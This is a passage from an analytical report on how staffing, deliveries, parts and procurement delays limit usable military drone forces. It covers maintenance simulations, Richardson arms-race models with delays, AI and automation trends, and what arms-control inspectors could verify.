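Changing one input at a time shows where better information or more money would matter. The first table starts from the fleet of reusable drones with five maintainers per aircraft.

| Change | Aircraft owned | Aircraft supported | Usable after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 246 | 246 |
| 150 aircraft delivered a year | 750 | 246 | 246 |
| 50 aircraft delivered a year | 250 | 246 | 246 |
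| 5 percent of maintainers leave each year | 500 | 271 | 271 |
| 500 experienced maintainers transfer in at the start | 500 | 305 | 305 |
| 450 maintainers qualify a year | 500 | 369 | 369 |
| Two maintainers needed per aircraft | 500 | 614 | 500 |

Halving deliveries would save up to $7.5 billion, at $30 million per aircraft, without reducing the number of aircraft the air force can use. Training more maintainers would increase that number until about 610 qualified each year, when the air force could support all 500 aircraft. Additional graduates would not increase it further until more aircraft arrived.

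A force can have good reason to buy more equipment than it can use at once. Spare aircraft can replace combat losses, and a government may have to order slow-to-build equipment before its people are ready. But these reasons don't justify every surplus. If deliveries stopped at 500 aircraft and the intake of maintainers stayed at 300, the air force would need about 17 years from the start to support the whole fleet, and many of the aircraft would probably be obsolete by then.

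For one-way drones, the choice of period matters as much as the inputs.

| Change | Launches in the first month | Months the stock lasts | Launches in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 2.4 | 180,000 |
| 2,000 crews | 120,000 | 1.1 | 180,000 |
| 500 crews | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 |
| Deliveries double when war begins | 60,000 | 3 | 240,000 |
| Drones stay useful for 24 months | 60,000 | 4.8 | 300,000 |
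| Drones stay useful for 6 months | 60,000 | 1.2 | 120,000 |

Doubling the crews doubles the first month's attacks but does not increase total launches over six months. The extra crews could still be worth paying for if the first weeks decided the war. A state expecting to fight for two months could use about 1,170 crews, while one expecting to fight for a year would have enough drones for only 333. Analysts who disagree about whether crews or factories limit a drone force may be assuming wars of different lengths.

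### How military planners do the calculation

These calculations treat each limit as a fixed number. On an air base, an aircraft may wait for a mechanic in the morning and a spare part in the afternoon, so planners use simulations. The U.S. Air Force's standard tool for maintenance staffing is the Logistics Composite Model (LCOM), which it developed with the research organisation RAND in the late 1960s. *The Logistics Composite Model* (Fisher, Drake and colleagues, 1968) described the model's core as a network of tasks and the order in which people do them.

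The simulation takes an aircraft from the available pool, prepares it, flies it and checks it for failures. A repair can start only when the right specialists, parts, equipment and workspace are free. After any repair, the aircraft returns to the pool. Planners first adjust the supply of parts until shortages ground a set share of the fleet, 8 percent for the F-16 fighter. They then adjust the number of maintainers until the squadron can fly its planned missions without leaving people idle or overworked. The scenario that needs the most people, usually a wartime one, determines how many posts the squadron gets.

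Pettingill (2003), in *An Analysis of the Efficacy of the Logistics Composite Model*, tested whether LCOM could also work in reverse, predicting how much a squadron could fly with the people it had. Pettingill entered the actual staffing, shifts and supply conditions of three F-16 squadrons at Cannon Air Force Base, New Mexico. For two of them, the simulated number of flights came within 2 percent of the real total for fiscal 2002, and for the third it was 12 percent too low. The close matches are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because Pettingill had first adjusted the parts supply until shortages grounded as many aircraft in the simulation as they had in reality.

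The same simulations include a case where staffing was not the limit that binds. In one squadron, filling every authorised maintenance post raised annual flights from about 3,880 to 4,085 when people worked ten-hour shifts and Saturdays. When they worked eight-hour shifts with weekends off, the extra people made no statistically significant difference. Repair shops were open for fewer hours and returned broken parts more slowly, so most aircraft were waiting for parts. Adding parts under those shorter shifts doubled flights from about 1,940 to 3,880.

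LCOM has also led planners to ask for too few people. Dahlman, Kerchner and Thaler (2002), in *Setting Requirements for Maintenance Manpower in the U.S. Air Force*, concluded that the service underestimated its needs, largely because its methods left out some of the work maintainers do in the field. The model also assumes that every maintainer is fully qualified. Pettingill reported that the share of trainees in Air Force maintenance jobs had risen from about 22 to 28 percent over several years, and that the command responsible for fighters filled only about 80 percent of its funded maintenance posts. A plan that counts every post as a skilled maintainer can therefore overstate the workforce, because some posts are empty and trainees hold some of the others.

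For a new drone, planners also have to guess how often parts will fail. Lt. Gen. Hurry of Air Force Materiel Command said the service had been "grossly inadequate" at forecasting, Harper reported. Hurry expects new computing methods to help choose the right parts, but no method can make up for the lack of a repair history.

System dynamics models track stocks and flows of people and equipment over several years, including how a shortage of one slows the other. McLucas, Lyell and Rose, in *Defence Capability Management*, used this approach to plan the introduction of Australia's MRH90 military helicopter. In their first simulation, which had two flying instructors, the force reached its final planned capability on June 5, 2011. Adding a third instructor finished pilot training several months sooner but did not change that date. The force also reached its first planned capability nearly two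 weeks later, because the extra lessons used helicopters that operational units needed.

Helicopters therefore appeared to be the binding limit. But the model could not stagger major maintenance, so several helicopters were sometimes out of service at once. McLucas and colleagues acknowledged that this flaw might have caused the result. They also used the contractor's delivery dates in every simulation, although they had identified late deliveries as a risk.

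The real program went much worse. Australia stopped accepting the helicopters for a year from November 2010 because of engineering and reliability faults. *Multi-Role Helicopter Program*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO), found that 27 helicopters had arrived by March 2014, but the program was about four years late and had not reached its first operational milestone for either the army or the navy. Most of those 27 were already with units or at the training centre. According to ANAO's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2024), the army reached its first milestone in December 2014. That was more than five years after the model's date for a first capability. Defence officials never declared the fleet fully operational, and the government decided to replace it. The most important limit was whether the helicopters worked well enough, and a forecaster who had examined only pilots, instructors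 and delivery dates would have missed it.

Staffing models have a better record when planners know where the shortage is. In the mid-2010s Gen. Mark Welsh, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, said the service was training about 180 drone pilots a year and losing about 240, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pipeline Trickle and the RPA Pickle*. The training system had been designed for 300, but its units had only 62 percent of their staff, so instructors were the binding limit. *Sustaining the Drone Enterprise* describes a model used to compare more than 50 policies and identify five that together would help fastest. The Air Force began to adopt them, and Welsh later expected 334 new pilots in one year and 384 in the next, according to the magazine's *RPA Crisis on the Mend*. If departures had stayed at 240 a year, the number of pilots would have gone from shrinking by 60 a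 year to growing by 144 in the second year.

New graduates may not add full crews straight away. RAND's *Hurry Up and Wait* (2024) describes fighter squadrons with too few experienced pilots to train the newcomers sent to them. Sending more graduates to such a squadron leaves more of them waiting for training.

### Judging an announced target

Governments seldom publish every input to these estimates, but outsiders can often find signs of a binding limit in satellite images, budget hearings or interviews with soldiers. Each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

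| Sign | Likely binding limit | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sit parked without crews | Operators or maintainers | The air force is storing them on purpose |
| Trained crews share drones or have none | Deliveries | The army trained crews early for a delivery due soon |
| Deliveries pile up awaiting inspection | Inspectors, or faults in the product | A large batch has just arrived |
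| Mechanics take parts from one aircraft to repair another | Spare parts | The air force is retiring that model |
| Schools have empty places while units lack crews | Instructors or recruits | A new course is about to start |
| Factories stand idle while officials repeat the target | Orders or money | The factory is changing to a new design |

The first sign will be hard to interpret for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because the Air Force intends to keep it mostly on the ground. Better evidence would be an exercise in which a whole squadron flew every day for several weeks with only its own maintainers.

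An analyst can then check a target in this order:

1. Restate it as usable aircraft on a given date, or as launches per month over a war of a given length.
2. Work out the yearly deliveries it requires, and compare them with signed orders and the rate over the past few months.
3. Subtract expected losses, retirements and obsolete equipment.
4. Find out how many operators and maintainers have qualified, how many qualify each year and how many leave. If the government has announced equipment but no staffing plan, treat its target as an upper limit.
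5. Calculate each limit separately, once at peacetime flying rates and once at wartime rates.
6. Halve and double every uncertain input. If the binding limit changes, give a range and name the input that decides it.
7. Compare the result with the visible signs. If the calculation points to a shortage of aircraft but rows of them are parked without crews, recheck the staffing figures first.

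## What these limits do to the pace of an arms race

When one state announces a larger drone force, its rivals must decide whether to build more drones too. The pace of the resulting race depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other and how long each takes to produce usable equipment in response. Long delays generally slow a race, but they can also give the side that is ahead a reason to attack early.

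### Richardson's model with a delay

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the pair that became a standard model of an arms race. For two states with forces of size x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

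The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a force grows. Each state adds weapons in proportion to its rival's force, at reaction rates k and l, while the burden of its own force slows this growth, at restraint rates a and b. The constants g and h stand for grievances that don't depend on the size of either force. The forces settle at a balance if restraint outweighs reaction (ab > kl), but grow without limit if reaction is stronger (kl > ab).

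Suppose two states have equal forces and no grievances, and both have a reaction rate of 0.3 per year and a restraint rate of 0.1 per year. When each has 1,000 drones, each adds 300 a year in response to its rival and gives up 100 a year because of the cost. Both forces grow at a rate of 0.2 per year and double about every 3.5 years (ln 2 / 0.2).

In practice the 300 drones arrive some time after the decision to buy them. If that takes τ years, each state is receiving equipment it ordered in response to the force its rival had τ years ago:

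dx/dt = 0.3 × y(t − τ) − 0.1 × x(t)

Once both forces grow steadily at a rate r, the rival's earlier force was smaller than its present one by a factor of e^(−rτ), so:

r = 0.3 × e^(−rτ) − 0.1

| Delay | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 7.4 times |
| 1 year | 4.4 years | 4.8 times |
| 2 years | 5.3 years | 3.7 times |
| 5 years | 7.6 years | 2.5 times |
| 11 years | 11.9 years | 1.8 times |

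Even an 11-year delay, the average for completed major American programs, does not stop the race. If both forces stopped growing, the rival force of 11 years earlier, to which each state reacts, would eventually be as large as the current one. Each state's reaction would then exceed its restraint again, and growth would resume.

The two sides may also have different delays. If one state cut its delay from five years to one while its rival's stayed at five, both forces would double about every 6.1 years instead of every 7.6. The faster state would eventually have a lasting lead, with a force about 25 percent larger than its rival's, but the rival's force would also be growing more quickly than before.

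Shortening the delay can speed up this race only to a limited extent, because even with no delay, the forces would still take 3.5 years to double. Raising the reaction rates has no such limit. With a five-year delay, raising both rates from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the doubling time from 7.6 years to 4.2, slightly more than cutting the delay to one year would. An analyst who studies only how quickly a state buys weapons could miss the larger cause of an accelerating race.

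### What the restraint rate measures

Richardson saw the restraint term as the fatigue of a country that spends heavily on arms. Smith notes that others have read it as the speed at which a state moves toward the force it wants, or as bureaucratic inertia. For drones, the term could also represent the retirement of equipment, in which case a rate of 0.1 per year would mean that equipment lasts ten years on average.

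If each small drone stays useful for 12 months, the retirement rate is 1 per year. A reaction rate of 0.3 is then far too low to sustain a race, and both forces would shrink. For them to grow, each state would have to order more than one drone a year for every drone its rival held. A race in short-lived drones therefore needs a much stronger reaction than a race in ships, even if the procurement delay is only a few weeks.

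The timing of restraint also affects the pace. A worn-out drone leaves the force at once, but a government may take years to cut spending it can no longer afford. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) applies the same delay to both reaction and restraint. In the example above, this would give doubling times of 4.1 years with a one-year delay and 6.1 years with a five-year delay.

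Their main result concerns states whose restraint outweighs their reaction. Without a delay, such states return to a balance after a disturbance. With one, they do so only if the delay is below a critical value. When both sides have the same rates, that value is:

τ = π / (2 × (a + k))

With a restraint rate of 0.3 and a reaction rate of 0.1, the critical delay is about 3.9 years. If the delay is longer, each state keeps receiving weapons it ordered before it felt their cost, and then keeps cutting after its force has become too small. The lead would pass from one side to the other and back about every 16 years, or four times the delay. Faria and Martynyuk also corrected a 1978 paper by Hill that had put the critical delay three times too high.

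Past that point, the forces can settle into repeated cycles if hostility levels off as arsenals grow. If hostility instead grows faster and faster, a small disturbance can start a runaway race. The theorem does not cover states whose reaction already outweighs their restraint, so it doesn't apply to the growing forces in the table.

If only the reaction is delayed and restraint outweighs it, the balance remains stable however long the delay is. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it, but this is too strong as a general claim because it depends on the delay in restraint. A state that buys drones month by month can cut its force quickly by stopping orders, so it should be less prone to swings in force size than a navy committed to ships for a decade.

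The evidence that real arms races follow Richardson's equations is limited. Richardson found support in the exponential growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914, but Smith points out that domestic arms industries or a shared fear of a third country could produce the same pattern. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 until about 1997, when the relationship stopped holding. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The doubling times above are therefore best used to compare the effects of different delays, not to forecast a particular race.

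### What the model leaves out

Governments often order weapons based on a forecast of what a rival will have. If each side correctly forecast the force its rival would have when its own order arrived, the delay would not affect the pace, and both forces would again double every 3.5 years.

Announced targets can speed up an arms race further, even if they are never met, because rivals may mistake them for reliable forecasts. The Pentagon has set a target of more than 300,000 one-way drones but has received far fewer. If a rival bought 300,000 in response, it would be matching a force that did not exist, and American planners would then have good reason to expand their own program.

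Procurement delays can also make an arms race more dangerous by creating temporary advantages. Suppose one state has 60,000 usable drones, and its rival has just ordered as many but needs 18 months to receive them and train crews. If the first state's leaders believe war is likely anyway, they have a reason to attack within those 18 months. A longer delay would slow the race but give them more time to act. If their own drones were also becoming obsolete, they would have an even stronger reason to attack early.

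Nuclear history offers a partial precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American policy gave more weight to using nuclear weapons first as the US lead over the Soviet Union narrowed. Both sides then built forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The United States never struck first, so a shrinking lead does not make an attack inevitable.

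A lead in drones is also far less decisive than a lead in nuclear weapons. The one-way force in the earlier example used up its stock in 2.4 months, so an attacker would need to win quickly or have factories that could replace drones as fast as it used them. The risk is greatest when leaders expect a short war, because a large stock of drones is then worth more than the ability to replace them.

Agreements to limit short-lived equipment such as small drones would be quick to carry out but also quick to abandon. At $5,000 per drone, maintaining a stock of 120,000 drones that last 12 months costs about $600 million a year for replacements alone. If two rivals agreed to halve their purchases, their stocks would fall by half within a year, and neither would have to destroy anything. But either could return to full production within months if it had kept its factories and suppliers, whereas a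 navy that cancels a class of ships may need a decade to reverse the decision.

A state can also keep spare factory capacity instead of a large stockpile, but its rivals would have trouble measuring it. Satellite images can show a factory but not easily how many drones it could make with more workers and parts. If a factory makes 2,500 drones a month and could make 10,000, a cautious rival will plan for 10,000. The owner may regard the spare capacity as insurance and see the rival's response as aggression.

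### Years for hardware, months for software

AI is improving much faster than armed forces can buy aircraft. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

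At that rate, AI would go through about seven doublings in the 26 months that separated the prototype and production contracts for the U.S. Air Force's uncrewed jet. Software that a design team chose at the start would be very outdated by the end. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work and do not test whether a small computer on a drone can recognise a camouflaged vehicle while an enemy jams its radio, so the military gain from each doubling could be much smaller.

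Software could still enlarge the usable force without new deliveries. Suppose an air force has 100 working drones, operators for 30 and maintainers for 80. An update that lets each operator fly three drones instead of one would raise the usable force from 30 to 80 as soon as the operators learned to use it. With maintainers for only 30, the usable force would stay at 30 despite the update.

An update can have that sudden effect only if several conditions hold:

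- The drones already have suitable cameras, processors and radios.
- The armed force is allowed to change the software. The U.S. Navy could not even inspect the code in its Orca undersea vehicle.
- Engineers have tested the update on that model, including under jamming.
- Military rules permit the new behaviour. Software that chooses targets adds little if a person must still approve every attack.
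- The update relaxes the binding limit.

Few forces meet all of these conditions today, and there appears to be no public case of an update suddenly multiplying the usable size of a fielded drone fleet. General Atomics needed about six weeks to return its uncrewed jet to flight after an autopilot error caused a crash. In Ukraine, AI targeting took about a year to spread from first-person-view drones to longer-range ones, which is very fast by procurement standards but not sudden.

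A rival could watch new aircraft arrive over several years and order its own, but it might learn of a software update only when the other side's drones began to behave differently. If its own drones lacked the right processors, it would have to spend years buying new hardware to respond to a change the other side had made in weeks.

### Whether autonomous weapons make races fast

Many researchers expect autonomous weapons to speed up arms races. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 paper in which Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that military AI could set off international races and undermine stability. This expectation is reasonable because small drones are cheap and use commercial parts, and software costs almost nothing to copy. A state that loses a drone does not lose a pilot, so its leaders may be more willing to use drones and to buy more.

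Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses game theory to argue that if each state does better by building weapons regardless of what its rival does, both will build them, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Dasdan's example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while governments elsewhere discussed how to regulate such weapons.

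The argument is sound if its assumptions are true, but they may often be false. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that some rivals prefer restraint as long as they expect the other side to show it, and that those rivals can avoid a race if they trust each other's information. The game also does not specify how fast forces grow. Two states could both be determined to build and still take 11 years to deliver anything.

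Ukraine is strong evidence that drone production can grow quickly. At its fastest, Ukrainian output grew about fiftyfold in roughly three years, doubling about every six months. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, and most of the drones replaced ones crews had just used. Most were also remotely piloted. Cheap Chinese parts and urgent need explain the growth better than autonomy does.

The American record, by contrast, shows that autonomous weapons do not produce a fast race by themselves. Three years after the Pentagon announced Replicator, the much larger program that followed had delivered fewer drones than Ukraine was expected to build in a day. The United States had money, advanced AI and a powerful rival in China, but it was not fighting for survival and had chosen to exclude many Chinese parts.

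### Organisations and skills as a brake

A second group of scholars expects military organisations to slow the spread of new weapons. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) that a state needs laboratories, test sites and experience to build advanced drones, and bases, trained people and new procedures to use them. They examined loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before attacking), surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

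Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any one weapon, so its military effect depends on how organisations choose to use it. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he adds that moving first with such a broad technology will usually bring only a limited advantage, partly because so many companies and countries are developing it. A state could therefore lose its lead in AI quickly yet stay ahead in the skill of using it.

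Within a few years, two armies that depended heavily on imported parts made drones a central weapon of the war in Ukraine. This counts against the prediction in The Diplomat's *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (2016) that simple countermeasures, such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, would keep drones from having a lasting effect on stability. Jamming defeated huge numbers of drones, but both armies kept using them, and Ukrainian units adopted fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance to get around it.

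The argument is much stronger for large drones and for trained people. Even the U.S. Air Force's fast-moving program for an uncrewed jet needs about six years from announcement to service. By mid-2026, Russia had fallen far behind its plan for training drone specialists, and the U.S. Air Force took years to end its shortage of drone crews. Ukraine also needed new organisations. It created a separate drone branch and learned in combat, with terrible losses, what other armies would have to learn in training.

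This argument is therefore strongest for complex systems and for states at peace. It is much weaker for small drones in a long war, when commanders have strong reasons to drop old procedures and many people gain experience at once.

### Whether AI could remove the limits

AI might eventually remove the shortages of labour and factories that slow a buildup. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also control robots that build more robots and factories, so production would no longer depend on the number of human workers.

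To estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, Binder used American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Using the same production methods, such an economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. A state with a two-year lead could have four times its rival's production. If some tasks still needed people, workers freed from other jobs could do them. With one task in 20 left to humans, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again.

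This would greatly change the earlier calculations, because robots could assemble drones, repair aircraft and build the motor factories that American firms now lack. A force that doubled every year would grow far faster than either side in Richardson's example, and the state with the best factories might not need to react to its rival.

But Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double at first, because robots are few today and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Prices of physical goods would initially rise as investors competed for equipment. Robots and drones both need motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, so an early boom in robots could make drones harder to build unless the government gave drones priority.

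Binder also wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. METR's results suggest that the gap is closing quickly in software work, but neither Ukraine nor the United States has yet tested an automated buildup. Ukraine's output grew so fast without one because it started from a small base and bought parts abroad. Forecasts for 2026 imply that its doubling time has already lengthened to about 19 to 29 months. An automated economy would be remarkable because it could keep doubling even from a very large base.

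The United States has so far seen little sign that AI has removed the physical limits. Firms fell behind schedule in 2026 because they lacked parts, and Air Force maintainers still have to refuel and arm jets by hand. Forecasts for the next two or three years should assume that these limits will hold, while forecasts for the mid-2030s should include a scenario in which robots have relaxed several of them at once. The best early sign of that would be factories that expanded output many times over without hiring more people.

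### How much warning a rival would have

Delays help arms control mainly by giving warning. Warning time runs from the first visible sign of a buildup to the day the new force is usable. The table combines the American record with figures for the illustrative factory from the section on service life.

| Change | Time to a usable force | Likely early signs |
|---|---|---|
| New large combat drone with mature technology | 5 to 6 years from the prototype contract | Budgets, contracts and test flights |
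| Small drones from a reserve factory | 3 to 6 months, if crews are ready | Hiring and large orders for motors and batteries |
| Crews for small drones | A few months | Recruitment campaigns and larger schools |
| Tested software update for existing drones | Days to weeks | Unusual exercises, or nothing |

Warning is useful only if a rival notices the signs and can respond in time. Russia advertised its recruitment of students, so outsiders could follow it for months. A purchase of ordinary motors would be much harder to interpret, especially in China, where civilian factories buy them in enormous numbers.

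The time between inspections also has to be shorter than the time needed for the fastest breakout, meaning a sudden expansion beyond the agreed limit. Suppose inspectors visit a closed drone factory once a year, and the owner can restart it in three months and then make 10,000 drones a month. If work began the day after a visit, the factory could make 90,000 drones before the inspectors returned. With visits every three months, they would return just as the first drones came off the line.

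### What inspectors could count

Past nuclear agreements relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty measured neutrons coming from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can establish what an AI system will do, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between rivals.

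Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend banning the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. Such a ban would be very hard to verify, because a technician could remove the human-approval step from the software the day after an inspection without changing the aircraft. It could still influence how armies train and what their allies will accept.

Large aircraft and vessels are the easiest systems to count. They need runways or ports, satellites can photograph them, and inspectors could check serial numbers against production records. A state would struggle to hide 200 extra combat jets along with the fuel, spares and maintainers needed to fly them. A state that gave up aircraft and then cheated would also have to wait for replacements to be built.

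Small drones are hard for inspectors to count because factories make them in huge numbers and the same frame can carry a bomb or a camera. Counting parts might work better, but civilian products use the same kinds of motor, so the totals would be reliable only if manufacturers recorded their customers. Infrared detectors for night use are more promising because only a few Western plants make them. Limiting their sale could slow some buyers, though not the states that own the plants.

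Control over the supply of parts can also serve as arms control without a treaty. China could slow both Ukrainian and Russian production by restricting exports of motors or battery materials. However, China would choose which armies to limit, and the restrictions would not limit its own.

Staffing falls somewhere in between. Training schools, instructors and depots take time to build up, and a state that suddenly needs thousands of operators usually has to recruit in public. But inspectors could not easily tell a military trainee from a civilian pilot, and the number of operators would become a poorer guide to the size of the force as autonomy improved. The number of depot staff for large aircraft would stay useful as a measure for longer, because learning to rebuild an engine takes years and software does not remove that work.

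### Choosing a limit that matters

A treaty can cap the number of weapons a country owns without reducing the number it can use. In the earlier example, an air force owned 500 combat drones but had enough maintainers for only 246. A cap of 400 aircraft would leave all 246 usable. Its government could accept the cap, be praised for restraint and spend the savings on maintainers. Negotiators therefore need to estimate each side's binding limit before they decide what to restrict, and repeat the estimate as the forces change.

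Limits on large aircraft and vessels, and on the bases and depots that support them, would be the hardest to evade. Restrictions on large exercises could also help, because a commander is unlikely to trust a swarm of several hundred drones that has never flown together under jamming, and an outdoor test of that size is hard to conceal. These restrictions would become less effective as simulations became more realistic. Caps on stocks of small drones would be much easier to evade, and limits on software easier still.

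Agreements to share information may be more achievable than caps. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, since governments are still working out how they want to use AI and private companies lead its development. Negotiations are also slow, so the technology could change before a treaty was finished. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so conditions seem poor for negotiating something more complicated. Fujimoto and Benz instead point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed reductions.

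The most valuable information about a drone force would be its actual deliveries, losses and number of trained crews, because without these figures rivals tend to plan against announced targets. The Pentagon's public delivery tracker already gives a rival some reason not to react to 300,000 drones that have not arrived. Governments will be reluctant to publish as much about crews and losses, because those figures would reveal when their forces were weakest.
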